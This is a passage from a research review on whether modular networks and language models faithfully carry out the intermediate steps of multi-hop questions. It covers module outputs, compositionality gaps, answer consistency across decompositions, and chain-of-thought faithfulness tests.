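The most flexible network was nearly as accurate as LXMERT, but its modules rarely returned the outputs their names describe, even though it was given a gold program for every example in both training and testing. This is a serious problem for the proposal to train systems on human-written steps, because the network ran the right steps in the right order and the modules still did not perform them correctly. The best combination of remedies raised the faithfulness score to 0.47, about half the maximum possible with the detector's boxes, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

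On DROP, the remedies did not have to cost anything:

| Network | Answer F1 | Error in module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with some gold programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| The same, with supervised outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| No sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| No gold programs, with a shortcut module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No gold programs, no shortcut module | 60.8 | 6.9 |

Subramanian and colleagues call the 8.4 a deterioration, which makes sense only compared with the 6.5. The shortcut module, extract-answer, picks an answer from the passage without any of the other steps. Removing it made the remaining modules more faithful but lowered the answer score by 2.7 points, probably because some DROP questions need operations that the other modules don't cover.

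### Why the remedies work

The most flexible count module receives the probabilities from filter and the visual features of each box, so it can identify what is in the boxes without relying on those probabilities. In one example, find gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, and count still returned the correct number, three. Because the answer was correct, it provided little training signal for correcting the find module.

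Simple addition removes that possibility. This version of count has no trainable parts and just adds up the probabilities, so training can correct a wrong total only by improving the modules before it. But twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one dog, and two overlapping boxes around the same dog can add up to two. The intermediate version has fewer than 300 trainable parameters and still doesn't receive the visual features, but it learns to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes.

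A second problem is that a language model's representation of a word depends on the words around it. In "red car", the representation of "car" also reflects "red", so a find module given only the representation of "car" may find only red cars. Subramanian and colleagues therefore removed the words a module wasn't supposed to use, then had LXMERT process the rest. In one example, find[llamas] had selected no llamas, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and none of the llamas in the image were eating. Without the surrounding words, it selected them correctly.

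The most direct remedy is to supervise the modules' outputs. For images, Subramanian and colleagues first trained the find and filter modules on another dataset, GQA, which has questions such as whether there are any red cars, along with labels for the correct boxes. For text, they used rules to guess which numbers and dates certain modules should return. Neither method needed people to label the modules' outputs for NLVR2 or DROP.

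Choosing the right set of modules also helps each module perform the step it is named for. If the program for a question about the longest touchdown has no module for picking the maximum, the `find` module has to select the longest touchdown itself, which is more than its name describes.

Theoretical work supports the general idea of restricting each module as much as possible. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, analysed simplified, linear networks and found that modules learned fully reusable operations only when the architecture completely separated the information relevant to each. Experiments on images of handwritten numbers supported this result. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found in small artificial networks that a modular structure does not generally guarantee specialized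 functions, and that specialization is more likely when resources are limited. Neither study tested question answering, but a word representation that includes information from the rest of the sentence does not separate information, and a count module with access to everything is not tightly constrained.

In later work, *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained modules without labels for their outputs. They noticed that find[field goals] in their DROP network gave different outputs depending on the question. For a question about the shortest field goal, find selected only that one, which left the minimum module with nothing to do. They added a training objective that penalizes the network when find gives different outputs for two questions about the same events. Some pairs came from DROP, and others included new questions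 without answers, such as "What were the field goals?"

The error in module outputs fell from 46.3 to 13.0, and answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5. These errors are higher than those for any single module, so Gupta and colleagues must have combined the module errors differently from the 2020 paper, and the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The network's outputs can also be consistent but wrong. When Gupta and colleagues paired only questions about maximums and counts, the network could satisfy the objective by returning the longest field goal for every question, and the error on a smaller set of questions fell only from 110.4 to 99.2. When they also included questions about minimums, no single field goal suited all three types of question, and the error fell to 25.9.

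### Do faithful modules cope better with new questions?

If the find module really finds all the dogs, it should also work in programs that the network has never run. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on NLVR2 with programs that were longer than those in training, had more filters or combined modules in a new way. The least faithful network tended to do best on these programs.

The result on DROP was the opposite. The training questions required maximums and "greater than", while the test questions required minimums and "less than". With gold programs, supervising the modules' outputs raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. However, the labels may have helped directly by teaching the modules their tasks, and the result comes from one split of one dataset.

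Gupta and colleagues' results are useful here because they trained without labels for module outputs. Their training raised F1 from 29.5 to 47.2 and from 55.6 to 62.3 on two small sets of questions with unfamiliar program structures. The DROP results are therefore reasonable evidence that more faithful modules generalize better, though they all come from older networks. The NLVR2 result remains unexplained, but the image modules, with an F1 of 0.47 at best, may not have been faithful enough to make a difference.

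More generally, a system that gets the answers right but the intermediate concepts wrong can fail when its rules change. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems in which a neural network recognizes concepts and fixed logical rules turn them into decisions. In its example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop whenever it should. But if the rules change so that the car may pass a red light in an emergency when no pedestrians are present, the same network could make it drive into someone.

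Marconato and colleagues call this a "reasoning shortcut", but they use the term more narrowly than most work on multi-hop questions does. Their car follows the required rule exactly, and its only error is in what it counts as a red light. They conclude that changing the architecture alone can't prevent the problem, because the answers often don't determine what each concept should mean. Labels for the concepts help most directly, but they are expensive to collect.

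### Expected outputs and used outputs

Module-wise faithfulness compares a module's output with what a person would expect. This differs slightly from faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which concerns whether the explanation matches what the model did. A model can meet either standard without meeting the other.

*VisProg* is a system whose programs call separately trained vision models. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) describes how it handled a question about whether a picture shows a plastic laptop or a plastic chair. The program queries a vision model about whether the laptop is plastic. The laptop is plastic, but the model gave "no" a probability of 0.69, and the system's final answer was also "no". A report that the system classified the laptop as not plastic, and answered "no" for that reason, would be accurate and would show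 an engineer what to fix, even though a comparison with expected outputs would count this step as unfaithful. Further training of the vision model raised the probability of "yes" to 0.99 and corrected the final answer.

In a manual check of 100 examples from each of three datasets, including NLVR2, most of VisProg's errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs.

The simple-addition network's count is by definition the sum of the box probabilities, so it depends entirely on the outputs of the earlier modules, yet the network's faithfulness score is only 0.28. Conversely, the flexible count module could receive perfect outputs from the filter module and still base its number partly on other visual features, and the score would not measure this.

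Subramanian and colleagues have a reasonable answer to part of this. They treat the program alone as the explanation, and say it is faithful if a reader can predict from it what each module will return. By that standard, a find[dogs] that returns only black dogs is misleading, however much the network relies on it. But their measure gives the same low mark to a module that does a different job and one that does its own job badly. The average score for find[dogs] was 0.71, while find[safety pin] scored 0.05. Safety pins are small and rare in the dataset, so the second module was probably trying to do what its name says and failing. (Some of the low scores also reflect things that are hard to draw a box around, such as grass and water.)

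The size of the improvement also depends on how faithfulness is scored. The scores of 0.11 and 0.47 are averages over examples. If every use of a module counts separately, the networks score 0.39 and 0.55. If near misses don't count against precision, they score 0.25 and 0.62. The remedied network scores higher on all three measures, but the difference is roughly fourfold only on the first.

Conclusions about modules in current language models also depend on how the modules are tested. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) studied Command A+, which sends each piece of text through a few of its 128 "expert" components. Nobody assigned roles to these experts, so the researchers grouped them by the kind of text they handled and switched off one group at a time. Switching off the Arabic group hurt the model's performance on Arabic far more than on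 anything else. The other five groups, which included Spanish, mathematics and code, failed the strictest test, and the results for some of them changed with the text or score used.

### Newer systems that call tools

Few recent systems train the find and filter modules together from scratch. In ViperGPT and VisProg, which *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) treats as successors to module networks, a language model writes a program that calls existing vision models. To count black cats, ViperGPT's program finds the cats, checks whether each one is black, and returns the number that are. The detector has already been trained to find cats, so it cannot learn from the final answers to skip the white ones.

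But one tool can be powerful enough to make the others unnecessary. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) tested ViperGPT with and without BLIP-2, a model it uses for simple visual questions but that can also answer complete ones. On questions with open answers, ViperGPT kept 95% of its average performance with BLIP-2 as its only tool, and 84% without BLIP-2. These models are old, but a program with several named tools may still get most of its answer from one of them.

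In many current systems, the model decides which tools to use as it goes. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025), a survey, describes this approach as more flexible than a fixed set of trained modules but with weaker guarantees that the resulting trace is faithful. The evidence so far supports that. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that zoom in on parts of a photograph before answering. Among the questions each model answered correctly, DeepEyes had zoomed in on a region containing the relevant object only 57% of the time, and Pixel-Reasoner only 43%. This resembles the 2020 finding, in which the answers were correct but the steps did not do what they were supposed to do.

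Hou and colleagues' remedy also resembles supervised outputs. They trained their own model, CodeV, with a reward for zooming in on regions that contain useful evidence, and it did so more often without losing accuracy. A year later, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, checked what such models do with the enlarged region. They replaced the first one with a picture that definitely contained the object or one that definitely didn't, then read what the model wrote next:

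| Model | Overlooked an object that was there | Reported an object that wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% |
| FaithTwI (Zhao and colleagues) | 8.7% | 2.2% |

CodeV had learned to produce the right intermediate output, but then usually wrote that the object was not in it. Even when the object was in a region CodeV had chosen itself, the model overlooked it in 84.1% of cases, so the swap doesn't explain the error. Zooming raised CodeV's accuracy by at most three points on the two benchmarks where Zhao and colleagues tested it with and without the tool. The model can often answer without the enlarged region because it always has the whole photograph too, just as the flexible count module had the visual features.

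Training can make this worse. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3% on one benchmark, but the proportion of irrelevant pictures in which it reported the object also rose, from 51.7% to 100%. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two models on six benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from better answers without the tool, and the models made little progress in using it to correct their mistakes.

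Zhao and colleagues blame training questions that don't require zooming. To train FaithTwI, they kept selecting questions that the current model answered better when given the correct enlarged region. They also rewarded the model for answering without zooming when it could do so reliably. In 94.5% of cases, FaithTwI recognized whether the object was present, and it was more accurate than CodeV on all six main benchmarks.

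However, their comparisons suggest that the selection was not the main cause of the better recognition. The figure was still 91.9% without the selection and the extra reward, but it fell to 51.9% without initial training on 1,000 worked examples of how to respond to an enlarged region. Without that training, the model again reported the object in nearly every picture that lacked it.

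## Do models that answer the whole question also answer its parts?

Most question-answering models have no modules whose outputs researchers can check. Instead, when a model answers a multi-hop question correctly, researchers can ask it each sub-question in a separate run and compare its answers with the gold intermediate answers. A model that can't name the bridge entity when asked probably didn't identify it while answering the full question. The test therefore counts correct final answers paired with a wrong intermediate answer, such as 1999 with *True Lies*.

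### Questions that need only one paragraph

There was good reason to expect models to answer many HotpotQA questions correctly while getting their parts wrong. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reads each of a question's ten paragraphs separately, so it can't combine facts from two of them. It still had an F1 score of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the leaderboard.

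One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn that the reserve protects bonobos, then look up the bonobo's former name, pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs provided describes an animal, so the reader can find the name there without first learning which animal the reserve protects.

People can take these shortcuts too. On 200 questions with a bridge entity, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two necessary ones. Min and colleagues also read 100 such questions and found only 27 that required more than one step. Another 35 had weak distractors, like the bonobo question. In 26, part of the question was redundant. For example, one asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures,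 but the company had only one founder. Eight were single-step questions to begin with, and the other four had wrong or ambiguous answers.

Harder distractors helped less than one might hope. When Min and colleagues chose distractor paragraphs likely to fool their model, its score fell to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after retraining with similar distractors. However, the model was close to chance on comparisons that need both facts, such as which of two writers was born first.

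These results show that shortcuts were available, but not which systems took them. For that, researchers had to test the systems on the parts.

### Right answers with wrong parts

Tang and colleagues tested this with 1,000 HotpotQA questions. Software split each question into two sub-questions and extracted the bridge entity from the paragraphs. Annotators then corrected the results and removed questions that needed only one step. The three systems they tested, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, were among the best of their time but are now outdated.

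| Whole question right, and | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| both parts right | 23.0% | 31.3% | 26.7% |
| only the first part right | 9.7% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| only the second part right | 17.9% | 19.1% | 17.8% |
| neither part right | 7.5% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| **Total** | 58.1% | 63.1% | 53.2% |

DFGN answered 58.1% of the whole questions correctly, but it got at least one part wrong in 60.4% of those (35.1% of all questions). The corresponding failure rate was 50.4% for DecompRC and 49.8% for CogQA.

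These figures are based on exact matches, so "1986 to 2013" counts as wrong if the gold answer is "from 1986 to 2013". With a looser rule that accepts most answers of this kind, the failure rates fall to 48.9%, 38.4% and 38.9%. For DFGN, the proportion of all questions that count as failures hardly changes (34.8% instead of 35.1%), but the failure rate falls because many more questions count as right on both the whole question and its parts.

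In the most common failure, the system got only the second part right, as with the Guns N' Roses question. It may have used a shortcut. Tang and colleagues noticed that the words near the answer in the paragraph often resembled the second sub-question, so a system could find the answer by matching those words without knowing the bridge entity.

Word-matching shortcuts are a weaker explanation for failures on the second sub-question. It has the same answer as the whole question and also supplies the bridge entity, so it should be easier, and matching words should work at least as well. Yet DFGN got it wrong for 30% of the whole questions it answered correctly. The systems probably did badly on short questions because they were trained on long HotpotQA ones. If so, some of the failures on first sub-questions may also be due to their form. The failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how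 often systems take shortcuts, because unfamiliar wording can raise it and it leaves out cases where a system could answer both parts but took a shortcut on the whole question.

Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, suggest that poor machine-written sub-questions may have affected Tang and colleagues' results. That seems less of a problem because annotators had checked every sub-question.

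Later language models made similar mistakes. In a small check of GPT-4 on four-step questions, *Cofca* (2024) found that about four of 20 correct final answers followed wrong intermediate answers.

### When a part is harder than the whole

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering*, tested models that write their answers instead of selecting them from a passage. They mainly used ComplexWebQuestions and rejected Break because it has no gold intermediate answers. One model, RAG, received passages that contained the answers to both parts of each question. It correctly answered 58.7% of the first parts, 65.1% of the second parts and 60.3% of the whole questions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model took shortcuts, because its score on the whole questions should have been clearly lower than its scores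 on the parts if it needed both parts to answer the whole.

Part of this result comes from the scoring. One question asks which team that won a particular Super Bowl had Reggie Bush as a player in 2011. The first sub-question asks for his teams that year, and the gold answer lists two. The model had to name both to get the sub-question right, but only one to get the whole question right. On questions of this type, RAG answered 66.5% of the whole questions and only 25.1% of the first sub-questions correctly, so the gap is weak evidence of shortcuts.

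Simple chains are a fairer test. On these, RAG answered 76.2% of the first parts, 61.2% of the second parts and 60.5% of the whole questions. It did almost as well on the whole question as on the second part alone, although only the second part gave it the bridge entity, which suggests shortcuts. But this pattern did not appear when Jiang and colleagues tested RAG on Tang and colleagues' HotpotQA questions, where it answered 21.7% of the second parts and 6.2% of the whole questions.

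### Shortcuts in a model's memory

A language model that answers without documents can still skip steps by using associations from its training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. A model trained on text where Johansson's name often appears near "United States" could give that answer without working out the year.

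In an earlier dataset, 85% of the questions were open to shortcuts of this kind. Yang and colleagues therefore built a new one, keeping only questions whose starting point and answer never appear together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. In cases where a model knew both facts, they asked it for the final answer with no written steps. The best 2024 models succeeded about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. When the models could write out their reasoning, they did much better and the type of bridge entity mattered less.

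The same two-step decomposition might fairly describe how a model directly answers one kind of question, but be very unlikely to describe how it answers another. If a model of that generation immediately answered the Johansson question correctly, it more likely relied on an association than on the two steps.

### Right parts with a wrong answer

Models also often answer every sub-question correctly but get the whole question wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) traces the name for this, the *compositionality gap*, to a 2022 paper by Ofir Press and colleagues, who found it in the GPT-3 models. The gap is measured as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it all answers correctly.

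In Tang and colleagues' results, DFGN answered both parts correctly but the whole question incorrectly for 4.9% of the questions, and answered all three correctly for 23.0%. Its gap was therefore 4.9/27.9, or 17.6% of the questions whose parts it answered correctly.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found much larger gaps in language models that answered from memory. Their tasks included giving the birth year of a book's author and the capital of the country where a park is located. The prompts contained ten example questions with answers but no intermediate steps.

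| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |

Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The two models that reason before they answer, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had smaller gaps than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which don't.

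These models are no longer current, but newer ones still have a gap. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-step multiple-choice questions for *Omanic*. One asks which political party in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida* was founded N years before 1968, where N is the number of different three-person committees that seven people can form. The intermediate answers are Bernard Shaw, Ireland and 35, so the party is Fine Gael, founded in 1933.

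Gu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when a model got all four parts of a question right, it answered the whole question correctly only about 60% of the time on average without chain of thought. Chain of thought added 21.9 points. When a model got three of the four parts wrong, chain of thought made almost no difference, presumably because the model lacked the facts it needed.

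A gap of this kind shows that a model can supply every fact in a decomposition and still fail to combine them. The gold steps, printed next to one of these wrong answers, would describe reasoning that the model failed to carry out. The gap doesn't show that the decomposition misdescribes the reasoning behind the model's correct answers.

### Changing one step

If a model carries out the steps in a decomposition, it should usually still answer correctly when one of them changes. Geva and colleagues tested this with a program that edits Break-style decompositions. It could add a comparison to the end, change the last operation, swap addition and subtraction, turn "both" into "neither", turn "highest" into "lowest", or remove a step. The program produced about 61,000 new questions from DROP and 8,500 from HotpotQA, and crowd workers judged at least 85% of the ones they checked to be valid.

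Every model in the study that was trained on a single dataset did worse on the altered questions. TASE, a model with separate components for tasks such as counting and arithmetic, fell from 83.5 F1 on DROP to 54.8. It scored 65.9 on the altered questions that workers had confirmed as valid, so faulty questions explain only part of the drop. On a stricter measure, *consistency*, which requires correct answers to the original question and all its altered versions, TASE scored 35.7%.

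Removing a step comes closest to asking a sub-question. For example, a question about the adult population of a village "excluding seniors" becomes one about its whole adult population. TASE scored almost 50 points lower on these questions, and Geva and colleagues take this as a sign that it struggles with intermediate steps. Awkward wording in some of the new questions probably contributed to the drop. The one above was worded "How many adult population does Cunter have?" But UnifiedQA, a more general model, did at least as well on the shortened questions as on the originals, although its scores on DROP were already low.

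Changing "both" to "neither" in HotpotQA questions lowered the score of a model called READER by 80 to 90 points. A model that has checked whether two plant groups both include tree-like plants should also answer correctly when asked whether neither does. The correct answer had changed from yes to no, so READER probably kept answering yes.

Training on altered questions raised TASE's consistency to 48.9% without lowering its score on the original ones. But its score on altered questions handwritten by another team rose only from 60.4 to 61.1. TASE seems to have learned the new forms of question more than the steps needed to answer them.

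### Three ways to ask the same question

Madhwal and colleagues ran the most thorough recent comparison of whole questions and their parts. They gave nine models the 1,433 questions, from six datasets, whose decompositions they had checked by hand, so a bad plan should rarely explain a wrong answer. The models had no documents and answered from memory, and there were three ways of prompting them:

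- *Direct*: the model receives only the whole question.
- *Assistive*: the model receives all the sub-questions in one prompt and answers them in a single response.
- *Incremental*: the model answers each sub-question in a separate call, with earlier answers filled in. A last call receives the original question and the chain of answers, and gives the final answer. This is a form of *factored decomposition*, the general name for answering sub-questions in separate contexts and then combining the results.

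These are the results for five of the models on Bamboogle, a set of mostly short two-step questions, and on the harder MuSiQue. The assistive and incremental columns show the percentage-point change from direct prompting.

| Model | Bamboogle, direct | Assistive | Incremental | MuSiQue, direct | Assistive | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | +18.5 | +26.7 | 9.2% | +7.0 | +7.2 |
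| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7% | +26.8 | +29.3 | 23.0% | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5% | +26.8 | +22.8 | 24.5% | +9.6 | +6.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6% | +3.2 | +2.4 | 53.9% | +0.4 | −7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | +1.6 | +1.5 | 47.5% | +5.0 | −2.0 |

Smaller models often gained a lot from the steps, while the frontier models of late 2025 gained little or nothing. Across all six datasets, GPT-5.1 gained 0.3 points on average with assistive prompting and lost 3.7 with incremental prompting.

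Madhwal and colleagues suggest that frontier models have learned to carry out the steps internally. A simpler possibility for GPT-5.1 is that, because they ran it at medium reasoning effort, it could work through its own steps before giving a "direct" answer. The comparison would then be between the model's own plan and someone else's. Incremental prompting may do worse because each call is isolated, so the model can't use the rest of the question to interpret an ambiguous name or detect that an earlier answer doesn't fit.

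The published figures also give a rough update of Tang and colleagues' failure rate. On HotpotQA, GPT-5.1's correct direct answers matched its incremental answers six times as often as they differed, so about 14% of its correct direct answers came with a different, and therefore wrong, answer from the steps. The equivalent rate is 29% for Llama 3.3 70B and 43% for Qwen3-8B, and on MuSiQue it is 24% for GPT-5.1. These rates aren't directly comparable with those from 2020, because they come from comparing final answers instead of checking each part, and the older systems had paragraphs to read. The mismatch is smaller in stronger models but hasn't disappeared.

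### What a mismatch can and can't show

A wrong answer to a sub-question isn't always good evidence that a model took a shortcut on the whole question, as an example from Madhwal and colleagues shows. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born. Asked directly, it correctly answered 5 August 1948, Larry Elmore's birth date. When given the sub-questions, it named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson, and gave his birth date.

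By Tang and colleagues' standard this is a failure, because the model answered the whole question correctly but got a sub-question wrong. But the model probably couldn't have produced Elmore's exact birth date without some connection to Elmore. It may well have identified him when asked the whole question and someone else when asked the sub-question. The Guns N' Roses case is different, because a model could find 1999 without knowing the film. A wrong answer to a sub-question counts most heavily against a decomposition when there is an easy way to reach the final answer without that sub-question.

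A model can also give different final answers to the whole question and its steps even when it identifies the bridge entity correctly. When asked the whole question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. When given the steps, it correctly identified the state as California but then named the wrong building.

Mismatches between a model's direct and incremental answers are more useful as a warning that an answer may be wrong. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1's direct answer was right about 69% of the time when it agreed with the incremental answer and about 32% of the time when it didn't. Madhwal and colleagues therefore had the model answer "I don't know" whenever the two disagreed. In 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset in their main comparison, this rule detected errors with a higher F1 score than asking the model whether it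 was sure.

The rule can't identify the right answer. In about two-thirds of frontier models' disagreements, both answers were wrong. The rule also misses mistakes that a model makes consistently, and the assistive version uses 5.6 times as many tokens as a single direct answer.

The warning may not come from the steps themselves, because a model that doesn't know an answer will often give different ones when asked repeatedly, whatever the prompt. Madhwal and colleagues compared their rule with asking the same direct question seven times and checking how often the answers agreed. The rule did better for three smaller models, but repeating the question did slightly better for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.61. For that model, disagreement may mostly reflect uncertainty about the facts rather than how it reasons.

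As with Bottman and colleagues' test, agreement between a model's answers to the whole question and to its parts is weak evidence that the model used those steps. A model could answer the Johansson question by association and still answer correctly, when asked separately, that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Olympics that year.

### Do the sub-answers help people judge a system?

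Users may care more about whether to believe an answer than about how a system reached it. Xie and colleagues tested whether sub-questions help users decide this. They used T5-base, a small model they had trained on whole HotpotQA questions but never on sub-questions. Fifty people saw 100 questions and predicted whether the model had answered each one correctly. It had done so for half of them, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

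| What people saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | 58.2% |
| Question, answer and sub-questions | 56.6% |
| Question, answer, sub-questions and the model's answers to them | 63.5% |
| Question, sub-questions and the model's answers to them, but no final answer | 53.1% |

Seeing the sub-questions alone did not improve people's predictions about the model, but also seeing the model's answers to them raised accuracy by about five points. The sub-questions in this experiment were unusually good, however. When Xie and colleagues used three ordinary decomposition systems instead, people predicted correctly only 53% to 58% of the time, no better than with the question and answer alone.

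People also remained too trusting. The reported averages imply that they accepted about two-thirds of the model's wrong answers when shown only the question and answer, and more than half when also shown the sub-answers. One reason may be that wrong final answers often came with correct sub-answers. T5 answered 85% of sub-questions correctly when its final answer was right, and 64% when it was wrong.

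Xie and colleagues describe the sub-answers as explanations, but the sub-answers come from separate runs and need not match anything the model did when answering the whole question. They are closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that highlights different words when it is right than when it is wrong, which helps users without showing how the system decides. Such signals can also mislead in individual cases. Someone who saw the sub-answer *True Lies* next to the final answer 1999 would have good reason to reject 1999, even though it was correct.

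## Do language models rely on decompositions more than on free-form reasoning?

Researchers can test whether a model uses the steps it writes before an answer by altering those steps and seeing whether the answer changes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) applied this test to chain of thought and two kinds of decomposition. Answers depended more on the decompositions than on chain of thought, especially when the model answered each sub-question in a separate context. The model is long out of date and the tests have critics, but nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on a newer model.

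### Three ways to write the reasoning

One question in the study is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With *chain of thought*, the model reasons in ordinary sentences and is then prompted for the most likely answer.

With *decomposition in one context*, which the paper calls chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes and answers sub-questions one at a time in the same text until it has the information it needs. It can see the original question throughout. For example, it wrote that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, then chose "Yes".

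*Factored decomposition* divides the work among separate calls to the same model. The paper prints only the last stage for this question, but its description of the method implies the following sequence:

1. *Decomposition*: The model reads the original question and lists sub-questions, each of which must make sense on its own.
2. *Answering*: One call receives only the question of when The Shins formed and returns 1996. Another receives only the question about Paramore and returns 2004.
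3. *Recomposition*: A last call receives the original question and both sub-questions with their answers, and chooses "Yes".

The two dates don't depend on each other, so one round of answers is enough. Other questions need several rounds. One example in the prompt asks for the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer. Its first list of sub-questions contains placeholders, much like Break's references. After a call returns LeBron James, the model rewrites the next sub-question as "Who is the wife of LeBron James?"

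Unlike BreakRC, this method gives the model the original question again at the end, and the final call can do reasoning that doesn't appear in any step. For instance, no sub-question compares 1996 with 2004. That comparison is easy to infer, but other missing steps aren't. For a question about when to watch out for vampires, the sub-answers stated that vampires don't exist, that they are active at night, and that the time to watch out is during a new moon. The model then chose "in dark places", which isn't in any of the sub-answers.

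### Cutting, corrupting and biasing the reasoning

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 300 multiple-choice questions each from HotpotQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with unstated steps), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). From HotpotQA, they kept only yes-or-no questions, so the study provides little evidence about questions like the Guns N' Roses one, where the answer is a name or date reached through several steps.

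They adapted two tests from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and a third from a paper that Miles Turpin and colleagues published the same year:

- *Cut the reasoning short.* The model has to answer after none of its steps, after the first step, after the second, and so on. The score is roughly the average percentage of these early answers that differ from the final one.
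- *Insert a mistake.* The researchers have the model falsify one step, then write the rest of the reasoning again from that point. One question asks whether Bright Eyes and Disturbed are both American rock bands. When the altered step made Disturbed a British hip-hop band, the answer changed from yes to no.
- *Add a misleading hint.* The user suggests a wrong option and asks what the model thinks. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the suggestion, it has left out something that decided some of the answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues read samples of the reasoning and found no mention of it.

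The first two tests measure slightly different things. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) says that cutting the reasoning short tests whether a model *needs* it, while inserting an error tests whether the reasoning *constrains* what follows.

These are the results, averaged over the four datasets:

| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
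| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Score for cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy change when every example had the answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

The last row shows results for a subtler hint, also from Turpin and colleagues, in which the correct option is A in every example in the prompt. This hint had little effect on any of the three methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise.

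The middle column shows the effect of the question format without the separate contexts. Changing only the format tripled the proportion of answers that changed after a mistake, but barely affected the score for cutting the reasoning short. It also increased the harm from the user's wrong suggestion by 7.8 points. Moving the sub-questions into separate contexts then reduced that harm by 19.9 points and nearly doubled the score for cutting the reasoning short, but lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

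That loss of accuracy disappears when the user is wrong. Subtracting each drop from the normal accuracy leaves about 65% for chain of thought, 57% for decomposition in one context and 73% for factored decomposition. When the model answered directly, with examples but no written reasoning, accuracy fell by 16.6 points to about 63%, so on this test it did better than with decomposition in one context.

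Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rank single-context decomposition above chain of thought for faithfulness, because they rescale the test scores and average them. They don't claim that any one test matters most, and a reader who cares mainly about hidden influences could reasonably reverse the ranking.

### Other differences between the methods

The prompt for the last call in factored decomposition includes an instruction that the other methods lack. It describes the sub-answers as "carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy" and tells the model to "defer to them on all matters". A model that follows this instruction will change its answer more often when a sub-answer is false or missing, and will probably give less weight to the user's suggestion. The paper has no test of factored decomposition without this instruction, so the instruction may account for some of the apparent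 benefit of separate contexts.

The instruction can't explain why decomposition in one context was so much more sensitive to mistakes than chain of thought, since neither method used it. The mistakes may have affected the final answer more in decompositions because the altered text is always the answer to a sub-question, and the final answer usually depends on it. In free-form reasoning, the altered text can be any sentence, including background. A chain of thought also gives the model a chance to correct the mistake. In one sample, the researchers replaced a step with the claim that seeing a full moon turns people into werewolves. The model then wrote that nothing special happens and kept its original answer.

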